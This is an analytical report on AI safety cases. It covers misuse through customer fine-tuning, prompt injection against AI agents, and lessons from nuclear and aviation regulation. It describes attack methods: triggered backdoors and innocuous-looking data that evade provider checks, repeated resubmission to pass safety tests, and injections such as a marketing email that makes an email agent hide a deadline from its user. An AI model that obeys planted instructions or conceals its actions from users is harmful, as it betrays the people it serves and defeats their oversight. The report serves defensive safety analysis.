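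Fine-tuning may change a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists fine-tuning for a specific domain and the opening of a fine-tuning service among the changes after release that could call for new tests. The institute's own testers use fine-tuning to find out how capable a model is. An inability argument based on the untuned model can therefore stop holding once customers fine-tune it.

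### Harmless-looking data and models

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model, and moderating its use. It calls these "point-wise" because each judges a single example or answer at a time. Citing Davies et al. (2025) and Guan et al. (2025), it warns that an attacker's data may look completely innocuous. The tuned model may also look benign in tests and reveal dangerous abilities only under a trigger condition the attacker knows.

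More random testing doesn't solve the problem of hidden triggers. A fine-tuned model might behave well in 3,000 random test conversations, but an attacker who trained a trigger into it knows which conversation produces the dangerous behaviour and can use it as often as he likes.

Training sets can also be too large for people to screen. In late 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples in one training set. A person who checked one every ten seconds would need about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years. Software has to do the screening, and if it judges each example separately, it will miss harm that exists only in the combination.

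Other researchers change the training, for example by adding safety examples to the customer's data. A provider can do this for every job without deciding which customers are malicious, although the customer's examples may still counteract the safety examples.

### The checks that providers describe

Providers differ in what they offer for fine-tuning and in which safeguards they describe publicly.

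| Provider | Models that customers can tune | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2026 | GPT-4.1 family and, for images, GPT-4o; existing customers only | Tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks those that fail |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 in private preview, four open-weight models | Screens the data, then tests the tuned model (described in 2025 for GPT-4-generation models) |
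| Google Cloud, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models, including 2.5 Pro | Measures quality; no safety checks described |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not named in its standard | Filters the data and automatically tests whether the model has become less harmless |

Google may run checks that its tuning guide does not describe. Anthropic negotiates a few exceptions to its checks, case by case, for extremely low-risk uses involving company personnel.

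The published test categories poorly match the harms that frontier safety cases address. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* has more categories, but none specific to biology, chemistry or hacking. The closest is "illicit", for advice on committing illicit acts, with shoplifting as the example.

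OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers in a category fail. To use invented figures, suppose the illicit category had 200 test requests, ten of them about weapons, and the limit was a 10% failure rate. A model that answered all ten weapons requests and refused the rest would have a 5% failure rate and pass. The tests should work better against crude attacks. Stanford HAI found that training on harmful examples broke refusals broadly, so a model trained that way would probably fail in several categories at once.

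Attackers can also try again. If a test catches nine harmful models in ten and each attempt is independent, a customer has a better than even chance of getting one through by the seventh attempt. Both companies tell customers which categories a model failed, because honest customers need that information to fix their data. Microsoft doesn't charge for a run that fails its safety test, but it records each verdict, so it could treat repeated failures by one customer as a warning sign.

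Microsoft keeps only the verdict from these evaluations, "deployable" or "not deployable", and does not store the training data in connection with them. This protects customers' privacy but leaves a reviewer with little evidence to examine. The same data can also get a different verdict later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A pass is therefore good evidence only if the date and version of the test are recorded with it.

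A single fine-tuning job can also produce several models. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three checkpoints, which are usable versions saved during training, and both let customers further fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. A safety case that relies on testing has to show that the provider tests every version a customer can run.

### Safeguards that fine-tuning doesn't touch

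A customer's training changes the model but not the programs around it. For example, Anthropic's real-time classifiers work the same way whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifiers are consistent across the environments where its models run, including those of partner companies. Its offline monitoring and rapid repairs also cover every environment, with some technical differences.

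Classifiers are the best candidate for an argument that covers every tuned model at once, but the developer has to measure them separately from refusals. Suppose refusals stop 95% of harmful requests and classifiers stop 95% of the rest. One request in 400 then gets through, or one in 20 if a customer has trained the refusals away. A red team that attacks both layers together measures the first rate, but the safety case for a fine-tuning service needs the second.

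The classifiers must also run on the tuned model's traffic, unlike those Anthropic left off its feedback platforms for eleven months. They must cover the relevant harm and recognise harmful answers even after the customer has changed the model's writing style. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring among the company's safeguards, but OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes only the 13-category test.

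Identity checks also cover the whole service. They make it harder for a banned customer to keep trying, but a verified customer can still be dishonest.

### Keeping the strongest models out

A provider can also decline to offer fine-tuning on its strongest models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new work but lists nothing newer than the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, for fine-tuning. OpenAI can then argue that the models customers can fine-tune are too weak to cause serious harm, provided its testers fine-tuned them as hard as an attacker would. Access to GPT-4.1 probably also adds little to what an attacker could do by fine-tuning a downloaded open-weight model, whereas there may be no open-weight substitute for a model as strong as Astra.

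OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service altogether. According to its schedule, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI still serves are due to shut down on 14 January, along with their tuned versions.

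OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the decision. Tessl, a software company, links it to newer models that need less fine-tuning. If the motive is commercial, OpenAI could reverse the decision for commercial reasons, so a safety case that relies on it would need a commitment to revisit the case before any reversal.

The decision also doesn't apply to every seller. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, existing customers can keep training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. OpenAI still listed GPT-4o in December, but in February Microsoft was advertising that it would soon be the only provider of fine-tuning for the model. Its list of tunable models includes GPT-5 but no Claude model, although Microsoft sells access to several. Anthropic's standard calls for documentation of how a model meets each requirement even on a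 partner's systems, and a claim that outsiders cannot fine-tune a model needs the same documentation.

### One model or the whole service

Repeating the original red-teaming for every customer is impractical. Anthropic's invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on its classifiers. The same effort on each of 1,000 tuned models would take 3 million hours, or about 1,500 working years. The developer has to decide which claims it can establish once and which it must check for every model with quick tests.

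| Claim | What it covers | When the developer must argue it again |
|---|---|---|
| The model still refuses harmful requests | One tuned version | After any further training |
| The training data is harmless | One training file | For every new file |
| Even after hostile fine-tuning, the model is too weak to help | Every tuned version of one base model | When tuning methods improve |
| Classifiers block harmful answers, whatever model wrote them | The whole service | When attackers adapt, or the service adds a platform |
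| The provider can trace a customer and withdraw a tuned model | The whole service | When a partner starts selling access |
| Customers cannot fine-tune the strongest models | Every seller the claim names | When any of them changes what it offers |

The claims in the first two rows are the weakest, because they describe things the customer controls. A developer should probably build the main argument on the other four and assume that a determined customer can remove the refusals. Data screening and tests of tuned models would still catch careless attackers and accidents by honest customers, but the safety case would not depend on catching every harmful model.

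The developer could test that argument by giving a red team ordinary fine-tuning accounts, with the real screening, tests and classifiers switched on, and measuring how long the team takes to get dangerous help. Unlike a test of the original model, this would test the service that customers buy. The result would apply to other customers' tuned models only to the extent that the red team chose its training data as well as a real attacker would, and the team could try only a few of the datasets that customers could upload.

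## Prompt injection: when the attacker is a third party

In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's AI agent will read, so that the agent acts against its own user. Unlike the attackers in the earlier cases, this attacker doesn't need to be a customer or to steal a customer's access or the model itself.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write answers. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order one box of printer paper. The agent opens a product page where a review says that shopping assistants should change the quantity to ten. The model receives the review as text, just as it received the user's request. If it treats the review as an instruction, it orders ten boxes.

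The user is now the victim, so the developer again faces the classic security problem of protecting a system from its environment. Most misuse safeguards don't help here. Refusal training targets harmful requests, and a request to change a quantity looks harmless. Identity checks vet the customer, who is honest. Banning the account would punish her, just as it punishes the owner of a stolen API key.

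Prompt injection can be more dangerous when vetted customers get models with relaxed safeguards. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier analyse malware with models that refuse fewer requests, so they routinely give the models files that attackers wrote. An attacker whose file could steer a model would benefit from the relaxed safeguards without applying for access.

### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long public contest to attack AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight companies. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with something the agent must not do. In one, a medical clerk's assistant had access to 100 patients' records,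 and entrants had to make it reveal another patient's records. The tools were simulated, so no real records were at risk, and entrants did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged the entries, and experts at the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model, and at least once for every type of forbidden behaviour.

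Many of these attacks were not prompt injection in the sense used here. Someone who talks the medical assistant into revealing records is a malicious user, and the victim is another patient. The paper calls such attacks direct and reports them separately from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive through material from a third party:

| What the attacker obtained | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
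|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. Entrants chose their own targets and methods, so the gap may partly reflect which scenarios suited each kind of attack. But the gap is large, and it is largest for actions, which distinguish an agent from a chatbot.

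After the contest, the organisers ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. These results show that attacks carry over from one model to another, but they reveal little about how often an ordinary attack would work, because the organisers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded.

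### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

A second competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried it out and gave no sign of it in its final answer. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

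Concealment weakens any safety case that relies on noticing attacks and responding. Users could check the logs of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these are too long and complex for people to inspect in practice. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures aren't comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, which is a percentage of sessions, not attempts. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

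Attackers in the test had the advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to aim for, but they could not follow up after the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. They cite researchers who have demonstrated injections against products in use, but the competition used constructed scenarios.

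A few skilled people made a large difference. One entrant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who can beat the best-defended model may therefore have a good chance against the rest, without needing to know which one a victim uses.

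### What the system cards report

Developers now publish injection results when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has the most detailed figures. The company tested the model with and without extra safeguards, in three settings:

| Setting (tries per scenario) | Successful tries, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
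|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200) | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen (200) | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing (10) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Success rates varied widely between scenarios. All the successes in the second row came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, and every attack failed in the other 13 scenarios. In browsing, attacks worked more than 40% of the time in the 11 scenarios where any succeeded, so the 3.70% average understates the risk for an agent that resembles one of those 11.

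The safeguards in the browsing test were probes that inspect incoming material for planted instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the score of zero a big deal, given OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but it is mostly due to the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 also scored zero with them, and 29.7% without them. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,290 tries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.23%, or higher if tries within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

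The probes were less effective in the coding test. They cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by two thirds, but on Mythos 5 the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic trained the automated attacker for this test on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Newer models aren't always harder to hijack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a hijack rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview, about a fifth of its successor's, in what appears to be the same browsing test. Upgrading to a better model could therefore make an agent easier to attack.

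Companies' prompt injection results are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported tests in only one setting, using attacks the company already knew. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra goes further, reporting that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an automated internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic's card, which uses a smaller set of Gray Swan attacks, puts Sol at 20.0% and Opus 5 at 2.0%. If the choice of attacks can move one model's score by seven percentage points, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be fairly compared.

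### What a low rate means at volume

If an agent obeys a planted instruction 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures is about 63%, the same as for the chatbot that refuses 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The chatbot's customer had to keep trying, but an attacker who plants an injection on a public page gets another attempt whenever somebody's agent reads it.

If a service's agents open a million pages a day and one page in 1,000 carries an injection (both figures are invented), they encounter 1,000 injections a day. If 0.1% of those succeed, the service should expect about 365 hijacked agents a year.

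For a 95% chance of a year without a successful attack, the success rate would have to be about one in 7 million. By the rule of three, supporting that rate by testing would take about 21 million failed attacks in a row. Participants in the 2026 competition made only about 272,000 attempts in total, spread over 13 models.

The 63% figure assumes that exposures are independent. Published results for repeated tries show how inaccurate this assumption is. The last column gives the result expected from the first-try rate if tries were independent.

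| Model and source | First try | Repeated tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

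The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of that model's system card. In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others.

When failures cluster in weak scenarios, a user whose agent avoids those scenarios is safer, but the expected number of hijacked agents across the service is still the hijacking rate multiplied by the number of exposures.

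The rate per exposure may also be higher than the rate in tests, because attackers can plant only the attacks that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If a model's rate is 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 tries to find one such attack, and can then put it where many agents will read it. The success rate against those agents could be closer to 50%, though it is probably lower because entrants tailored each attack to a conversation they could see.

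Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is good for an agent inside a company's own network but weaker for one that anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on his own account with pages he wrote himself, and nobody is harmed or alerted until he has an attack that works.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

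The builder of the agent can also argue that a successful injection would achieve little. Suppose the shopping agent can spend at most £50 per order and deliver only to addresses the customer has already saved, and the shop's ordinary software enforces both limits. If each of the 365 hijacked agents places one order, customers can lose at most £18,250 in a year. With a limit of £2,000 per order, they could lose up to £730,000. To get the same reduction by making the model more resistant, the builder would have to cut the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 40,000.

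A safety argument based on a £50 spending limit resembles the inability argument for misuse, because it hardly depends on what the attacker writes. A reviewer can check the limit by reading the settings and trying to place an order for £51. The limit also stays the same when the builder switches to a new model, whereas a measured attack success rate does not. An argument based on measured resistance to attacks is more like a safeguards argument, which needs new evidence whenever attacks improve.

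The limits have to be outside the model. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy, which tells it when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In tests with confusing workplace tasks, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra, but it made no real difference to Astra's data leaks (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). These tests covered only the models' own mistakes. An injection that controls the model might also make it skip the confirmation.

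Other measures don't depend on the model resisting the attack. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url detects when a manipulated ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, then shows the user the data and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms it. Microsoft's FIDES is stricter. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it prevents indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It uses information flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence.

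Confirmation screens still rely on the user. Somebody who sees 50 a day will probably stop reading them, and a hijacked agent may describe a bad action in reassuring words. The screen should therefore show the details of the action, such as the amount and the delivery address, rather than the agent's explanation of it.

Limits on permissions also can't prevent harm that an agent does through normal use of them. The email assistant that hid the contract deadline had only marked a message as read and written a summary, which is its job. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, and a builder could block few of them without making the agent useless. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user, but an assistant that answers email needs to do both.

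A builder can reasonably use both arguments. Fixed limits suit harms that are large and easy to define, such as spending money, deleting files or sending data to strangers. For misleading summaries and bad advice, the builder must rely mostly on the model's measured resistance, and should state in the safety case how many failures to expect.

### Whose claim it is

The company that trains the model may not be the one that builds the agent, and neither controls the websites the agent visits. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) distinguishes developers, who create or adapt AI models and systems, from system operators, who deploy them, though one company can be both. Under the code, developers and system operators must ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that the risk of granting them has been assessed.

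The code also says how to handle threats that the developer can't resolve, and prompt injection fits that description. The developer must tell the operator about the threat, and the operator must include it in its own analysis and tell users. Developers should also share test results with operators, and operators must run their own tests before deployment.

In the shopping example, the company that builds and runs the agent should be responsible for the top claim, that customers won't suffer serious losses through injection. Only that company knows how many pages its agents read, which tools they have and how much they can spend. But it also needs the model developer's evidence about how well the model resists injection.

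That evidence may not apply to the builder's product. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but that attackers could hijack it through a graphical interface. The best results in Anthropic's card also depend on safeguards that the company describes as part of its own products. A builder that buys only access to the model would need to check whether it gets the same probes and classifiers. RobotCorp faced a similar problem in the trial mentioned earlier, when it tried to reuse a developer's safety case without the oversight that the case relied on.

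The developer's part of the argument should therefore be a conditional claim that attackers of a stated kind succeeded at a stated rate, on a stated date, in a named setting with named safeguards. The builder then has to show that its agent meets those conditions or run the tests again, and has to repeat this when the developer replaces the model. The code requires both developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

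The website owner is the hardest party to place among the code's roles. The code has a third role, the data custodian, for whoever controls the integrity of the data that an AI system needs to function. Taken literally, this definition might include a shop whose product pages an agent reads. But the shop may not know that the agent exists, and it has made no promise to the agent's users. An honest shop has some reason to help by removing reviews addressed to shopping assistants or asking customers to confirm unusual orders. The site's owner may also be the attacker, so the builder's safety case should not rely on such help and should assume that any page an agent opens could be hostile.

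## Separate safety and security regimes in nuclear power and aviation

Several companies share responsibility for the risk of prompt injection. On a British nuclear site, one operator is responsible for both accidents and attacks, but it addresses them under different laws and in different documents. Aviation divides the work further, often between different regulators.

### One nuclear regulator, two sets of principles

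The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has regulated nuclear safety, security and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) in Britain since 2014. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022) gives the Energy Act 2013 as ONR's legal basis. ONR is a single regulator, but its inspectors use separate sets of principles to assess safety and security.

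The security principles are newer than the safety principles. Until 2017, ONR largely prescribed security measures. It then began to set outcomes and let operators choose how to achieve them, as it already did for safety. ONR (2023) calls this the world's first outcome-focused framework for nuclear security.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Main law** | Nuclear Installations Act 1965, plus general health and safety law | Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 |
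| **What the operator writes** | Safety case | Security plan |
| **What it must show** | Risks from faults and hazards are as low as reasonably practicable | The site achieves the required protection against theft, sabotage and loss of sensitive information |
| **Where the scenarios come from** | Mostly the operator's analysis of faults and hazards | Mostly the government's design basis threat |
| **Who reviews it** | ONR's safety inspectors | ONR's security inspectors, who approve the plan and then check that the site follows it |

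Nuclear safety and security use the same form of argument. Under ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), inspectors examine a security plan's claims, arguments and evidence, though they sample plans rather than check every part. In its guidance on new reactor designs, ONR says that the early security submission "might be described as a Security Case", which the operator later develops into a plan for a particular site.

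Nuclear safety and security differ more in how they decide what is safe enough. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives inspectors numerical risk levels for accidents. If a site's accidents have more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing 100 or more people, inspectors should consider the risk unacceptable. If the chance is below one in 10 million, they should not press for further improvements. These figures guide inspectors and have no legal force. For security, ONR grades protection mainly by the possible consequences of theft or sabotage.

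Levels like these would be hard to apply to attacks because, as with the infusion pump, nobody knows how often to expect one. Even if ONR assumed one attempt at such sabotage every 1,000 years (an invented figure), the site would have to stop all but one in 10,000 attempts to reach one in 10 million a year. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 exercises without a failure.

ONR accepts performance tests for things that engineers can't calculate, such as how guards respond, provided the sample is large enough and represents the range of operating conditions. AI developers who rely on red teams have to meet a similar standard, and the sample is usually the weakest part of their evidence.

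### A threat the operator doesn't choose

The government issues the design basis threat, reviews it every year and revises it every three years. At the time of the 2022 principles, the business and energy department issued it, drawing on assessments from bodies such as the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre. Operators must use the document to design, evaluate and test their protection, and must collect their own intelligence on new threats between revisions.

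The principles identify insiders as one of the most serious threats because they already have authorised access. Emergency plans must also cover severe attacks beyond the design basis threat, at least to the extent that the operator can limit their consequences.

This arrangement avoids a problem with Anthropic's 2025 safeguards case, in which Anthropic itself decided which states and employees to leave out, then argued that it had protected the model against the rest. A nuclear operator can't remove an awkward attacker from the government's list, and the government has intelligence that a company lacks. But if the government underestimates an attacker, the mistake can affect every site, and few outsiders could notice it.

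### Where the two meet

According to ONR, nuclear operators following the 2014 safety principles would not normally consider malicious acts such as sabotage when deciding which preventive measures safety law requires. They should still consider how to limit the consequences of such acts.

Suppose a valve could release radioactive gas if it opened at the wrong time. The safety case covers faults that might open it, and the security plan covers saboteurs who might. Both have to consider what happens once the gas escapes, because filters and evacuation plans work the same way whatever the cause. ONR wants emergency teams not to assume a cause until someone confirms one, so that they don't lose time deciding who should handle the event.

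The operator can put safety and security assessments in one document if it wants. ONR cares that the documents together meet both sets of requirements, and warns that combining them does not bring security under safety law or the reverse. (The earlier dispute over merged and linked arguments is therefore one that operators can settle for themselves.)

When safety and security requirements conflict, ONR sets no general order of priority. The security principles say that safety and security measures should not compromise each other. The 2026 draft adds that no single requirement should dominate the others or unbalance the design. The operator has to find a solution that satisfies both laws and persuade ONR that it does.

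In an emergency, workers in a building that stores plutonium need to get out within seconds, but guards want to search everyone who leaves. The operator could let the emergency exit open freely into a fenced yard and have guards search people there. This works for a fire, but if the accident releases radioactive dust, holding people in the yard might harm them. The operator then needs another solution, such as a search point farther away, and may have to pay for a second fence.

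ONR has been bringing safety and security regulation closer together. In 2022 it broadened its security principle on staff competence to cover human performance more generally, partly to align it with safety regulation (ONR, 2022). The draft of the new safety principles requires safety cases to connect with security cases where appropriate. The consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version.

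### How aviation divides the work

Aviation has three kinds of rules that bear on deliberate harm:

- **Airworthiness.** A manufacturer must show that an aircraft design is safe before airlines can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU.
- **Airport and passenger security.** These rules cover matters such as screening, baggage and access to aircraft. In the EU, national authorities apply common rules and the European Commission inspects their work. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does most of it.
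- **Cyber security that affects safety.** Since 2021 EASA's rules have required manufacturers of new large aircraft designs to protect their systems from unauthorised electronic interference that could endanger the aircraft. Newer EU information security rules, known as Part-IS, cover organisations as well as aircraft.

Part-IS has applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and many airports since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026. Each organisation must manage the information security risks that could affect aviation safety and report serious incidents to its authority within 72 hours. Data theft that can't affect a flight is outside these rules, although other laws may cover it. An organisation that already meets equivalent requirements under the EU's general cyber security law can count that compliance towards Part-IS.

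This makes safety regulators partly responsible for cyber security, so they need to be able to judge it. Bloomfield and colleagues' 2019 slides describe a claim tree they made for an aviation regulator. Besides claims about the aviation system, it included claims about the regulator: that it can carry out its cyber duties, that reviews of changes to safety cases take cyber security into account, and that existing standards cover cyber security adequately. AI developers' safety cases also rely on a competent reviewer, but they rarely include a claim that there is one.

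### The locked cockpit door

After the hijackings of September 2001, the FAA required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors by April 2003, and an international standard followed in November 2003. Airworthiness rules require these doors to resist bullets and blows of 300 joules, roughly the energy of a 75 kg person running into them at 10 km/h. Safety regulators therefore certify the doors, which are a security measure.

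They also foresaw that a secure door could endanger the aircraft if both pilots became unconscious and nobody could open it. American and European certification rules require a way for cabin crew to enter if the pilots are incapacitated. On the Airbus A320, a crew member can enter an emergency code on a keypad to unlock the door after a delay. A pilot inside can refuse entry with a switch, in case a hijacker has forced somebody to reveal the code.

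This design works against a hijacker outside the door and an unconscious crew inside it, but not against a dangerous person inside. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and did not let the captain back in, though he asked to enter, knocked and tried to break down the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

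The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in March 2016 that the co-pilot had planned and carried out the crash in order to kill himself. He had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. The BEA listed several likely reasons:

- the co-pilot feared losing his licence;
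- he might have lost income, because he had no specific insurance against becoming unfit to fly;
- German rules did not make clear when a threat to the public outweighed medical confidentiality.

The BEA also found that the door, built to resist intruders, had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash. Its recommendations concerned medical checks, confidentiality, loss of income and support for pilots. It did not recommend redesigning the door, which still had to keep hijackers out.

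The same certification rules covered both intruders and incapacitated pilots, but not a pilot who was conscious, authorised and malicious. This gap is hard to attribute purely to safety and security people failing to talk to each other. There had also been warnings. In November 2013 a captain of LAM Mozambique Airlines locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. Three months later an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot locked out his captain and diverted the flight to Geneva, where everyone got off safely.

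Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did. When one pilot went to the toilet, a cabin crew member would come in, chiefly to open the door if something went wrong. In 2016 EASA relaxed the advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017.

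Airlines that dropped the rule argued that it had added risks because more people entered the cockpit and the door was open for longer. This gives a hijacker more opportunity, and the extra person could also be malicious. It is uncertain how well the extra person would stop a determined pilot. The EU put more lasting effort into the pilots themselves. Its 2018 rules require a psychological assessment before an airline employs a pilot, and access to a support programme.

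No fix to the door therefore satisfied both requirements, because whoever controls a lock strong enough to keep out hijackers can also keep out rescuers. Regulators could still reduce the chance that a malicious pilot would be alone in the cockpit.

### What separation gains

Separate regimes let people specialise. A safety inspector needs to know how pipes crack and pumps fail, while a security inspector needs to know how people break in, deceive guards or recruit employees. If the two groups merged, security specialists would probably be in the minority, as they are in the engineering teams that Johnson and Kelly describe.

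Separation also helps keep secrets. ONR publishes its security principles but shares the annexes with the most sensitive details, including how it grades sites for theft and sabotage, only with people who need them and can protect them. If the whole safety case depended on those details, many more engineers would need clearance to work on it.

Each regime can also follow its own schedule, an advantage that Johnson and Kelly claimed for linked arguments. Nuclear operators usually carry out a comprehensive safety review every ten years and update their safety cases in between, while the government reviews the design basis threat every year.

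Finally, separate duties prevent a company from trading safety for security, or the reverse, without saying so. An operator with an excellent accident record still has to satisfy the security regulations. If the two were combined into a single risk score, a large improvement in one could hide a weakness in the other.

### What separation costs

In *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, the security engineer Mike StJohn-Green observes that safety and security in many organisations share no management below the company board. By the time a conflict reaches the board, it is far too late to change the detailed design. He describes the basic disagreement as fail-safe against fail-secure. When something breaks, the safety team wants the system to enter the least harmful state, while the security team wants it to stay closed to intruders. An electronic lock that loses power, for instance, can either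 release the door or hold it shut.

StJohn-Green, like Johnson and Kelly, notes that safety analysis assumes honest operators. If the safety team leaves dishonesty to the security team, and the security team concentrates on outsiders, a malicious employee may get little attention from either. ONR's emphasis on insiders directly addresses this gap, but it appears in the security principles, where a safety engineer might not look.

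Other threats are hard to assign to either safety or security. StJohn-Green points out that an attack aimed elsewhere, such as ransomware meant for office computers, can hit a control system. This resembles an accident because nobody wanted to damage the reactor, but it spreads like an attack and can disable several systems at once.

Standards can create contradictory demands or resolve them badly. StJohn-Green warns that engineers could read IEC 62859, a standard on combining nuclear safety and cyber security, as an instruction to consider security only after they have settled the safety architecture. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead advises considering the two together and repeating the process as the design develops.

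### Whether one regulator should do both

One regulator can oversee both safety and security without merging the two regimes, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does. ONR sees both the safety case and the security plan, so it can refuse a design in which one undermines the other. An operator that gets contradictory demands can also take them to one regulator. ONR employs specialists in each subject, so specialist expertise doesn't depend on having two regulators.

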